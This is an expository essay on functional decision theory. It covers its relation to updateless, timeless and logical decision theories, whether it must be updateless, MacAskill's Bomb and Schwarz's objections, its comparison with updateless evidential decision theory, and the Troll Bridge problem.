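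Another of Bensinger's reasons supports the opposite conclusion. He had heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics. On that description, FDT is only the idea of choosing by imagining that one's decision function returns different outputs. The theory of anthropics holds that an agent needs only decisions and the products of probability and utility, and that it makes no sense to ask what she should expect to experience. Bensinger thought a name for FDT alone would help people assess the two claims separately. If updatelessness belongs to the theory of anthropics, then FDT is the broad idea that Demski and Garrabrant describe.

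A separate LessWrong comment shows the same tension. It calls FDT a new name for the main group of UDT-like theories, explicitly excluding TDT, but adds that one can accept FDT without some of the ideas associated with updatelessness. Perhaps FDT was meant to be an updateless theory that readers could accept without accepting all of Dai's reasons for it. This is a guess, but it would fit nearly all of these remarks.

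### The published text

The 2017 paper is closest to Carlsmith's account, provided the agent intervenes on the output of her function and not on a physical act. Equation (4) uses the do operator and does not condition on the observation. Bensinger conceded that the paper "failed to make it clear" that versions of FDT could use conditioning. The paper introduced FDT in a form closer to CDT because he and his colleagues thought that would be easier to explain.

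Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "a decision theory", which is compatible with Demski's view that it is a family of theories but does not help us decide how large the family is. According to Bensinger, they used the singular because they were writing for philosophers, who already use "CDT" and "EDT" for dozens of different proposals. He guessed that people around MIRI would group ten decision algorithms into about eight theories, while a philosopher would group them into about two.

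Demski's reading is also supported by equation (4), which takes P as an input and does not require it to be a prior. One could therefore regard the equation as a template that gives TDT under one choice of P. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not choose P that way in their worked examples. Fiona refuses to pay after receiving the letter, which she would not do if her P already included its arrival. The equation allows an agent to update, but an agent who did so would reject one of the paper's recommendations.

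### Later usage

Philosophers outside MIRI have mostly used the name for the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) targets that paper in order to have "a clear object of discussion". Schwarz introduced FDT through its recommendations on blackmail, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the transparent boxes. Only in the twin prisoner's dilemma is the recommendation the same whether or not the agent updates. A critic who works from these recommendations will therefore think of FDT as updateless, whatever its defenders say about a wider framework.

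On LessWrong, usage has moved towards Carlsmith's account. Bensinger wrote in 2018 that some people had started to use "FDT" for variants of UDT that resemble CDT, which he found confusing because the name was supposed to cover the whole family. The 2022 post on comparability likewise defines FDT as updateless CDT for agents who are algorithms. Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) starts from Parfit's hitchhiker and sets out to define a logical do operator, so it ties FDT to interventions on logical facts.

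But the broad reading persists. The Alignment Forum's entry still describes the framework as agnostic about updating, and the 2025 post on the guard and the inmate assumes in its argument that FDT is updateless but criticizes FDT in its summary for updating. LessWrong's entries support both readings. The entry on TDT describes FDT as an attempt to set out the motivation that TDT and UDT share, ideally under one umbrella term. But it also says that FDT has replaced TDT, and the entry on FDT calls it "a replacement". People do not normally use that word for a theory that includes the old one as a special case, though it could be used that way.

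The case for counting TDT as FDT is that both theories model a decision as an intervention on the output of a computation, use much the same graphs, and give the same answers to most of the paper's problems. Counting it would also avoid the need for another name for the idea they share, though people around MIRI already had one. The case against is that a TDT agent gives in to mechanical blackmail, that Levinstein and Soares call FDT the successor to TDT, and that one of the paper's authors attributes FDT's results to the fact that it doesn't update. This second case is stronger by all three standards, though less clearly by later usage than by the other two.

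### Logical decision theory as the broader name

On Arbital, the broader name is logical decision theory, often shortened to LDT. Arbital states its principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm", and describes LDT as a family of recent proposals, none of them clearly better than the others in every respect. FDT appears there as an expected-utility formula within the family. In the notation used so far, it is:

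Q(s) = [argmax over π of Σⱼ P(Q = π ▷ oⱼ) · U(oⱼ)](s)

Q is the agent's decision algorithm, s is what she perceives, and π is a policy. The triangle stands for logical supposition, so P(Q = π ▷ oⱼ) is the probability of outcome oⱼ supposing that the algorithm outputs π. The agent finds the best policy and then applies it to s.

Arbital calls this formula updateless because the agent chooses policies instead of actions. This explanation is incomplete, since an agent can also choose a policy after updating. The formula is updateless because s plays no part in the sum, provided that P is a prior. It then agrees with Bensinger's account, since it is updateless and the triangle could stand for more than one kind of supposition.

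Arbital also classes TDT as a logical decision theory, but defines it by how it calculates the triangle. TDT starts with a causal model in which some nodes stand for logical facts, sets one of those nodes, and follows the arrows. The page applies this method to Parfit's hitchhiker once she has reached the city. If she supposes that her algorithm returns "refuse" there, she concludes that she would have died in the desert, so she pays. This is the recomputing version of TDT, and it supports Yudkowsky's earlier claim that the theory solves the problem.

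The page also lists four recommendations that logical decision theories share: taking one box in Newcomb's problem, paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, refusing XOR blackmail, and petting the cat in a variant of the smoking lesion where a parasite makes people fond of cats. A TDT agent who recomputes what she has observed makes all four choices. The list omits mechanical blackmail and counterfactual mugging, where she would fail, so it suits a family that contains both updateful and updateless theories.

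LDT also includes theories that use no causal graph. Proof-based decision theory takes "my algorithm returns this output" as a premise and formally proves what follows from it. LessWrong's overview of logical decision theories introduces the approach with computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof and cooperate. Such a program fits the principle that defines LDT, but not the account on which FDT intervenes on a node in a graph.

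With two names available, Demski's framework could be called LDT, and TDT could belong to it without being a form of FDT. Garrabrant would also have a name for the claim that one is one's algorithm. But people have not used the names consistently. Demski was still using "FDT" for the framework in 2021, and according to LessWrong's overview, most people have never heard of logical decision theory. A later LessWrong commenter does distinguish the two. The commenter understands MIRI to be fairly confident that the correct theory is some form of LDT, and regards FDT as one particular formalization, which handles many of the standard problems but has known faults.

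## Must functional decision theory be updateless?

If Demski's framework were called LDT, TDT would have a category to belong to, and the argument about labels could stop. But an agent who chooses the output of her decision function would still have to decide what to do when a blackmailer's letter arrives. Whether she should pay depends on whether the reasons for choosing an output also commit her to comparing outputs as if she had not seen the letter.

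Some arguments for functional decision theory do not require it to be updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT agents imagine their act changing while the function behind it stays the same. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. In one of their examples, ten agents who reason alike can each spend $1,000 on voting, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. CDT agents who expect the others to stay at home will stay at home too. An agent who chooses the output of the function they share compares $999,000 with nothing, and votes. She can first update on everything she has seen, because she cannot learn from any of it what the function will return.

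Updatelessness follows only if we add the premise that possibilities the agent has already ruled out should still count when she compares her options. Yudkowsky and Soares support this premise with arguments from utility, precommitment, self-endorsement and the value of information. We can test each argument against both kinds of updateful agent, the one who holds her observation fixed and the one who recomputes it for each output she considers.

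### Acting as one would have committed to act

The argument from precommitment has two premises. First, an agent who knew she would face the transparent Newcomb problem would bind herself in advance to leave the $1,000. Second, if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without the binding. Yudkowsky and Soares add that binding oneself takes foresight and often money, and that an agent who acts as if she had bound herself needs neither.

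The first premise is also true of updateful agents, and this creates a problem for them. An agent who holds her observation fixed averages $11,000 in the transparent problem, but would average $990,010 if she were sure to leave the $1,000. Before the game, she would pay up to $979,010 for a device that forced her to leave it. Without the device, she takes both boxes if she sees a full box. An agent who recomputes doesn't need a device in this problem, but she does in counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, she would sign a contract to pay on tails, since it is worth $4,950 to her. Without the contract, she refuses to pay once the coin has landed tails. Both kinds of agent fail the test, though the second fails it less often.

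Critics reject the second premise. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own causal consequences, and calls this global CDT. He says it can be best to be the sort of person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act. He would likewise say of blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker that the act is irrational but comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. Demski replied in the comments that the levels of evaluation ought to agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy takes the best actions.

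MacAskill's position is consistent. Binding removes an option, but an agent who has not bound herself still has it and can ask why she shouldn't use it. The drawback of his position is that an agent with the best disposition must regard herself as making a mistake each time she acts on it.

In the argument from self-endorsement, Yudkowsky and Soares use this drawback to test decision theories. They expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. CDT does not, because a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future dilemmas. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that rationality can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses. Their FDT agent passes the test even after she has received the blackmail letter. She does not want to switch to CDT, even temporarily, because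 she calculates that she would receive more such letters if her function gave in to them.

Updateful FDT fails here as well. Suppose that Omega will toss its coin on Tuesday, and that on Monday an updateful agent can rewrite her own decision procedure. She will turn herself into someone who pays, because her expected gain is the same $4,950. But her new procedure will be updateless only about what she learns after Monday, and will still use what she knew before. If Omega had already tossed another coin on Sunday and told her it landed tails, she would gain nothing on Monday by becoming someone who pays for that one. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about CDT agents, who would keep using CDT for any dilemma already under way.

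The self-endorsement argument therefore gives an updateful agent a reason to stop updating from now on, but no reason to evaluate her choices from the prior she held before she learned anything. The printed theory also passes the test only with the right P, since an agent who already knows whether she is guard or inmate would prefer a different procedure.

### Information and winnings

Economists generally hold that free information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. So would an updateful FDT agent who holds her observation fixed. Blindfolded, she is back in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. With her eyes open she expects $11,000. (This assumes that the predictor knows about the blindfold.)

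An agent who recomputes loses nothing by learning more here, but she does in the mugging. Suppose Omega lets her choose whether to hear how the coin landed before she says whether she would pay on tails. If she doesn't hear, she agrees to pay, and the deal has an expected value of $4,950. If she hears, she will refuse after tails, and Omega, foreseeing this, will give her nothing after heads. She would therefore pay up to $4,950 to avoid hearing the result.

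Agents who follow equation (4) as printed can put a negative value on information, although Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents never do. In the earlier example, a man tosses a coin, offers the agent $10 or $20, and pays nothing if she would have answered differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent who sees the coin can get stuck asking for $10. An agent who has not looked has only one output to choose, so she asks for $20 and gets it. It would therefore be worth paying something not to look. An agent who chooses a whole policy from the prior avoids this problem, because one of her policies is to ignore what she sees. But even she can lose by being well informed if someone punishes her for having the knowledge.

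Yudkowsky and Soares think the precommitment and information arguments get their force from the argument from utility, which is that FDT agents get more of what they want. They say anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide the textbooks on the correct theory from her. Updateful agents win less on average over all the cases that might arise. The updateful agent who holds her observation fixed loses in the transparent problem and pays the mechanical blackmailer, and both kinds of updateful agent miss Omega's prize.

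But Schwarz measures winnings differently. He points out that among people who are looking at a full box, those who take both boxes go home with $1,000 more, and that among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. He concedes that purely selfish FDT agents often come out ahead on average across a population, but he thinks a fairer test is which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. On that test, the updateful agent who holds her observation fixed does better than Fiona.

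Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma, so they do not count it against FDT if a mind reader pays people for following EDT. They admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. For example, if someone punishes whoever acts as a copy of Fiona does, Fiona always loses and a CDT agent may win, although the punishment depends only on acts. In the version that Schwarz refereed, they wrote of the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". Those words matter for updating because they make it fair to reward an agent for what she would have done had she seen something else. Someone who thinks such behaviour is irrelevant to her present choice will not accept the restriction as neutral.

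The argument from utility therefore cannot support the other arguments. Scoring an agent by her average utility over all the cases that might have arisen already takes the point of view of the prior, and the question was whether she should take it. Demski likewise said, when he read a draft of MacAskill's critique, that FDT maximises expected utility according to the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill found it striking that the 2017 paper never states this criterion.

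Precommitment seems to me the better foundation because it uses a standard that the updateful agent herself accepts. Before she looks, she agrees that she should bind herself to the updateless choice, and she changes her mind only after looking.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which changing one's mind afterwards looks like the only sane choice. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if the agent takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If the predictor had predicted Left, she would have left that box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

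Suppose the prediction concerned what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and let burning to death be as bad for her as losing $100 million. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left for nothing. Under equation (4), she intervenes on N(bomb):

| Output on seeing the bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb, costs nothing | Bomb, costs $100 million | Less than a trillionth of a cent |
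| Right | Bomb, costs $100 | No bomb, costs nothing | Almost exactly $100 |

She takes Left and burns to death, and would take Right only if she valued her life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. An updateful agent who holds her observation fixed compares a loss of $100 with a loss of $100 million and takes Right, as CDT and EDT agents do. Bomb is an objection to ignoring the observation, so someone who accepts the objection can still choose the output of her decision function.

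An agent who recomputes prefers Left, despite the bomb, for almost any prior expectation about which box she would take. If she had expected to take Right, the bomb is evidence that the predictor was accurate, and she calculates that an output of "Left" would have meant an empty box. With the figures above, she prefers Right only if she had given herself less than about one chance in a million trillion of taking it. She would then have been so sure of taking Left that she concludes from the bomb that the predictor made a mistake. She is as unstable here as she was with the mechanical blackmailer.

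MacAskill draws a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, from the case. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring her, she should take the option that brings her most. Commenters on his post pointed out that this principle, though it sounds undeniable, implies that the hitchhiker who has reached town should keep her money, since she is certain of both things, and that anyone who can see the million should take both boxes.

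A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gave a simpler example. A good predictor bets two dollars against an agent's one on a fair coin toss. The loser may refuse to pay, and the predictor will pay only if she predicts that the agent would have paid had he lost. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who loses should keep his dollar. An agent who follows this principle never collects when he wins, while one who pays when he loses gains 50 cents a bet on average. This is counterfactual mugging with small stakes, and paying doesn't seem insane here.

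Bomb is also persuasive partly because of its extreme numbers. Another commenter remarked that most people, whatever decision theory they held, wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If she is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. Taking the box with the fine in it still seems odd, but no odder than paying the driver.

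MacAskill's description, in which the predictor ran a simulation of the agent, also omits what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, the prediction depends on N(no bomb), not on N(bomb). The real agent then sees a bomb only when the predictor has erred, and burning is worse for her than losing $100, so under equation (4) she takes Right. The objection works only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. But then an agent who sees a bomb cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares about the real agent, she has a reason to take Left even if she is updateful, because she is probably the simulation and taking Left will lead the predictor to leave the box empty.

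A selfish agent has no such reason. If she is the simulation, nothing she does will matter to her, and if she is real, Left kills her. The commenter who worked this out concluded that an updateless agent cannot have selfish values of this kind, because she assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and not to her own place in them. He didn't think this was a serious drawback in designing an AI, but he thought it gave a version of the Bomb argument that works for humans, who plausibly do have such values. If we suppose that the predictor didn't use a simulation, this complication doesn't arise and the table above applies unchanged.

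Demski's own reply is that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of getting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". The construction supplies the probabilities by which to judge those agents. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left faces a bomb once in a trillion trillion times and saves $100 every other time. Criticizing her policy for that one time is like calling a bet at excellent odds foolish because it lost. If the predictor never errs, the construction cannot put such an agent in front of a bomb.

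He adds that this is ordinary game theory. If we draw the problem as a single-player tree of chance events and choices, the updateless agent picks the strategy with the highest expected value for the whole tree. Anyone who insists on Right also requires her strategy to be the best one from every point onwards, including points that it almost never reaches. Demski also claims that trees of this kind cannot represent unfair problems, which gives him an answer, for the problems they can represent, to the complaint that nobody has defined fairness.

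This shows that taking Left follows from the theory, and that the disagreement is over whether a situation's history matters to the choice. Suppose we told the agent only that one box will kill her and the other costs $100. To a CDT or EDT agent, that is the same decision problem as Bomb. Demski considers it a completely different problem because it leaves out the history, but Schwarz thinks how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. The gambling comparison doesn't settle this, because a gambler who has lost usually has no decision left to make, while the agent facing the bomb still has to choose.

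Schwarz gave an earlier, milder case of the same kind. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and will never be in such a position again. Schwarz says he should of course pay, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If ruin costs $1,000,000, an agent following equation (4) refuses whenever the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million. An updateful agent who holds the letter fixed pays.

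### Objections that updating does not meet

Other objections would remain even if FDT agents updated on everything they observed. Schwarz thinks it equally insane to cooperate with one's twin in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent has observed nothing relevant to the twin's choice. His doubts about supposing that a function returns something other than its actual output apply to any agent who considers more than one output.

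MacAskill adds that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their decision procedure. A predictor might only check where the agent comes from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the natural reading of FDT, an agent would treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes. She would then take both in most realistic Newcomb problems, although the appeal of taking one was a main motive for the theory. Several commenters were happy with this result, because taking one box does not change where the agent comes from. Demski thought there might be a weak link between the agent's choice and other people's. If people who grew up with a certain fairy tale tend to take two boxes because of it, then supposing that the agent's decision procedure had a different output might mean supposing that some of them chose differently too.

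A related worry is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if its meaning is reversed abroad. He argues that nothing about the machines themselves determines which reading is correct, so there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's function. One commenter replied that it is enough for the predictor's computation and the agent's to match under some translation relevant to the problem, as a simulation that outputs "une boîte" matches an agent who says "one box". That helps in Newcomb's problem, where we know what the outputs are for, but it is not yet a general account of when two systems compute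 the same function.

All of these problems arise whether or not an agent updates, so they give no reason to prefer either kind of agent. They also mean that giving up updatelessness to escape Bomb doesn't by itself make FDT acceptable to its critics.

### Whose prior, and from when?

One objection to updatelessness is that an updateless agent's choices can depend heavily on her prior. One form of this objection is mistaken, because a policy judged by a prior can still respond to evidence, as in the case of the commuter and his umbrella. MacAskill describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and knows he prefers hummus. Judged by his prior, MacAskill says, he should choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by that prior is to eat whichever he turns out to like.

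An updateless agent can even learn that she should stop paying Omega. Suppose Omega repeats its offer many times with the same coin. Her prior gives a 90% chance that the coin is fair and a 10% chance that it has two tails. At each toss, the prize depends on what she would do at that point in the sequence if the coin landed tails. Her best policy, which she can follow without updating, is to pay the first nine times in an unbroken run of tails and refuse from the tenth. A fair coin has only a 1 in 512 chance of landing tails nine times in a row, so her prior gives too little weight to worlds where this happens and the next toss could land heads to justify paying again.

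The real difficulty arises when an updateless agent's prior omits a possibility. If she never considered that the coin might have two tails, she will pay every time. A Bayesian who updates would also go on believing that the coin was fair, but she would keep her money, because she only needs to know that this toss landed tails.

Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, is meant for agents in this position. When the agent thinks of a possibility that her prior omitted, she asks what probability she would have given it at the start, then follows the policy that is best according to the enlarged prior. If she first thinks of two-tailed coins after thirty tails and decides that she would have given them 10%, she stops paying at once. She has changed her prior because she thought of a new possibility, without treating the thirty tails as evidence. In practice, it may be hard to revise a prior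 this way without updating. Seeing thirty tails made her think of two-tailed coins, and if it also raises her estimate of the probability she would have given them at the start, she has updated after all.

Another question is how far back the prior should go. Schwarz's example Procreation pushes it back as far as possible. A man deciding whether to have children is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10 and non-existence 0, and there is a 5% chance that his father followed some other theory and would have had him anyway. If his decision function returns "no children", he exists with probability 0.05, so the expected value is 5. If it returns "children", he exists and is miserable, which is worth 10. He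 therefore has children and gets 10, when he could have had 100 by remaining childless.

This calculation uses a probability of existing that he can never have held. If he takes his own existence as settled, he stays childless, and nobody would call him irrational. But it is hard to say why he may take his existence as settled when Fiona may not take the full box as settled, since both are effects of the function whose output is in question. A defender could accept the theory's verdict in Procreation as well as in Bomb. She could also say that an agent's prior begins when the agent does, which is a sensible limit on updatelessness, but equation (4) does not include it.

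The problem is worse for human beings, because they may have no prior to go back to. A person whom Omega approaches has no record of the probabilities she held before she learned anything, and she probably never held any. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody could solve their equations even with a full model of an agent's beliefs, and MacAskill says he is very glad not to run CDT, EDT or FDT in his own head. This difficulty counts against all three theories as practical procedures, but an updateless theory is harder still to follow. A CDT agent has to know what she believes now, while an updateless agent also has to know what she would have believed without her evidence, and there may be no single answer to that.

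### Paying for other reasons

Demski allowed that someone who rejects updatelessness may still want to pay in counterfactual mugging. There are several other ways to justify paying, and they do not all cover the same cases.

An agent may pay because she suspects that she is Omega's simulation, though this reason has the same limits here as in Bomb. She may pay because she promised to or otherwise bound herself before the toss, but in Nesov's version of the problem she has no chance to do so. Or she may care about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. In that case she would pay even knowing that it landed tails, so whether she has updated makes no difference.

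Schwarz defends CDT by changing what the agent cares about. Someone with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than give in, so he refuses by ordinary causal reasoning, even after updating. If each twin cares about the other's prison sentence as much as her own, staying silent is the better act for both. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced such agents, and says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. This is plausible as psychology, since people who refuse blackmail do often seem to be moved by pride. But it doesn't justify refusing in the original puzzle, where the agent wants only to lose as little money as possible.

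### Recasting the theory as one about commitment

A July 2026 proposal tries to end the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of commitment, rather than a rival account of rational choice, and renaming it commitment theory. An agent commits herself once, now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on she refuses blackmail, pays the driver and takes Left in front of the bomb because she is committed to doing so, and she can agree with Schwarz that these acts are not rational. Decision theorists would still work on which kind of "if" to use, while commitment theorists would work out how far the commitment extends.

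This proposal comes close to MacAskill's global CDT. The main difference is that a single open-ended commitment also covers dilemmas the agent never foresaw, such as an offer Omega makes only after the toss. The proposal removes a good deal of pointless disagreement, since both sides already accept that an agent would benefit from being bound in advance.

Its supporters are only partly right that the commitment is good by definition. It benefits the agent when predictors examine her after she has made it. If Omega has already tossed the coin, told her that it landed tails and finished predicting her, a commitment made now that covers this offer just costs her $100. The proposal's answer is that hardly anyone has been predicted in enough detail for this to matter. That may well be true, but it depends on people's circumstances and does not follow from the definition.

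The proposal also raises the older questions in new terms. To know what it would have been good to commit to, the agent needs probabilities from some earlier time, and choosing that time means choosing a prior. She must also be able to keep the commitment with the bomb in front of her, and the proposal leaves open whether a human could.

A related argument is that an agent needs strange metaphysics to make the stronger claim that refusing or taking Left is the correct choice, and not just one she is committed to. She has to think that her own reality may be impossible, that she can change the past, or that other branches of reality exist and matter. Several people replied that she is comparing strategies in a model and doesn't have to believe in its other branches, just as someone calculating the odds at dice doesn't have to believe in worlds where the dice fell differently. Yudkowsky and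 Soares had already made a similar point about determinism. A deterministic CDT agent also considers acts that it will not perform, so if it is a delusion to think that one controls a function, so is thinking that one controls one's own act.

The comparison is fair for control, but it leaves out a difference that matters for updating. A CDT agent who supposes that she acts otherwise keeps everything she has already observed fixed, whereas Fiona, when she supposes that she refuses, must also suppose that the letter in her hand never came. She can suppose this without any special metaphysics, but she still needs a reason to give it weight when she knows that the letter came. Dai's first formula provides one by making the weights of the candidate worlds part of what the agent cares about. An agent who cares only about the world she turns out to be in has different weights, and the appeal to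 the prior gives her a reason only before she observes anything.

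## Functional decision theory and updateless evidential decision theory

An agent who agrees to judge her options from a prior must still decide what "if" means. She can intervene on her policy, as in the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, or she can condition on it:

Policy FDT: π* = argmax over π of E(V | do(N = π))

Updateless EDT: π* = argmax over π of E(V | N = π)

N again stands for her whole decision function, and under both rules she computes the expected value from the prior and then performs π*(x). The rules differ only in the do operator. Carlsmith opens the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* by asking where FDT and updateless EDT disagree, which is in effect asking whether that operator ever matters.

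### When the two rules agree

Intervening on N and conditioning on it have the same effect on variables downstream of N, but conditioning also changes anything else that the policy is evidence about. The two rules therefore agree if no variable in the model influences N and N correlates with other variables only through its effects. Each policy must also have a prior probability above zero, because otherwise the evidential rule cannot evaluate it.

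Yudkowsky and Soares state a similar condition for acts. They write that CDT, EDT and FDT all agree when, apart from the decision function that produces the agent's act, everything that correlates with the act is an effect of it. Newcomb's problem breaks this condition, since the contents of box B correlate with the act but are not an effect of it. The contents are, however, downstream of N, through the prediction. Once the agent thinks of herself as choosing the output of a function, the contents count as an effect of her choice, and the two kinds of "if" give the same answer.

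The same is true of most of the problems discussed so far. In counterfactual mugging, N influences Omega's prediction and has no connection with the coin. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 whether the agent intervenes on it or conditions on it.

### XOR blackmail from the prior

XOR blackmail shows how much of EDT's bad reputation comes from updating. The predictor sends his letter only if the homeowner has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and, as before, termites would cost her $1,000,000 and the predictor demands $1,000.

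| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An ordinary EDT agent who has received the letter ignores the two cells where no letter comes, so she still pays. A predictor who knows this can collect from her in 99 cases out of 100.

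An updateless EDT agent compares the averages in the last column. Termites are equally likely under both policies, and the policy of paying adds 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 to her average loss, so she refuses, as an FDT agent does.

The letter misleads the ordinary EDT agent because it depends on both the termites and her policy. Similarly, if a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, anyone who sees it lit can infer the position of one switch from the position of the other, even if the switches are unrelated. Before the letter arrives, her policy is no evidence about termites, so the condition for agreement holds. Conditioning on the letter creates the correlation that the predictor exploits.

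Yudkowsky and Soares stress that knowing herself better would not help the EDT agent here, because she pays even if she knows exactly what her motives are and even if she already knows that she will pay. The only way they see to stop her is to make her so certain of refusing that she cannot condition on paying. They do not consider having her evaluate the policy from the prior, which also stops her and does not require that certainty.

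### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

To separate FDT from updateless EDT, we need a case where the agent's policy is evidence about something it does not affect. The smoking lesion looks like one. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. They give their EDT agent a model in which smokers have the lesion and non-smokers do not. If she conditions on her act, refraining is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and smoking is worth $11,000, so she refrains. These figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but here refraining does not reduce her risk of cancer.

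The argument mentioned earlier, that an agent who knows how strongly she wants to smoke learns nothing more from deciding to, is called the tickle defence (the "tickle" is the craving). It goes back to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Suppose that 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it. An agent who feels the craving then has a cancer risk of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%. This is bad news, but it is the same for both acts:

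Smoking: 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000

Refraining: 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $108,000

So she smokes, even though she follows EDT.

An updateless agent also smokes, although she does not condition on her craving and so seems unable to use this defence. The craving is an input to her decision function, and her policy specifies what she does if she has it. The lesion makes that input more likely but does not change the mapping from inputs to acts. A policy of smoking when she has the craving is therefore no evidence that she has the lesion, and whenever she has the craving, smoking is worth $1,000 more to her than abstaining.

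The smoking lesion problem is harder for an evidential agent if the lesion alters what she values and she cannot tell whether it has. Yudkowsky and Soares model the problem this way, with one decision function for people who like smoking and another for people who would give up a dollar to avoid it. The agent's choice then depends on which sentence she conditions on. "The function for people who like smoking returns 'smoke'" is a mathematical claim whose truth doesn't depend on who has the lesion, so it is no evidence about her health. "The function I am running returns 'smoke'" is evidence that she is running the function for people who like smoking, and hence that she is ill. If she conditions on the mathematical claim, she smokes, as the FDT agent does. To get this result, both an evidential agent and an agent who intervenes have to identify themselves with a definite function.

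Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it. If the agent lived among other EDT agents, none of them would smoke, so there would be no correlation for her to fear. For the problem to work, she must live among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know that they do. The post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) adds that an agent who does not satisfy the premises of the tickle defence is hardly choosing at all, but just smokes or doesn't.

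One attempt to repair the example, *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, offers a variant that, according to its author, CDT gets right and updateless EDT gets wrong. The author had previously found it plausible that every case that seemed to need causal reasoning really needed an updateless point of view.

Garrabrant was still close to that position in the exchange. He said that one has to "cheat" to make updateless EDT and updateless CDT differ, by giving the agent "weird non-Bayesian epistemics", because a proper Bayesian has the tickle defence. He then conceded that all actual agents have weird epistemics of some kind. One source that is hard to avoid is that an agent reasoning about its own reasoning cannot be sure that the reasoning is sound.

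### Troll Bridge

Demski built his main example, in *Troll Bridge*, on that uncertainty. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a stupid reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0.

In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for proofs of the form "if I do this, my utility will be that" and takes the action with the best utility it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Almost everyone believes that PA is consistent, so the agent would be safe if it crossed. But PA can prove the following sentence, which we can call S: "If the agent crosses, its utility is −10." The proof goes like this:

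1. Suppose that S has a proof, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing leads to something better than −10.
3. If the agent crosses, PA can also prove that it crosses, by following its program step by step. PA then proves that its utility is −10 and that its utility is some other number, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent's utility really is −10.
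5. So if S has a proof, S is true. We have shown this within PA.
6. By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", PA can prove S itself.

The agent finds this proof, sees that staying is worth 0, and stays.

Demski does not blame this agent for refusing to cross, since it acts only on what it can prove and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. He objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure. It reasons as if crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

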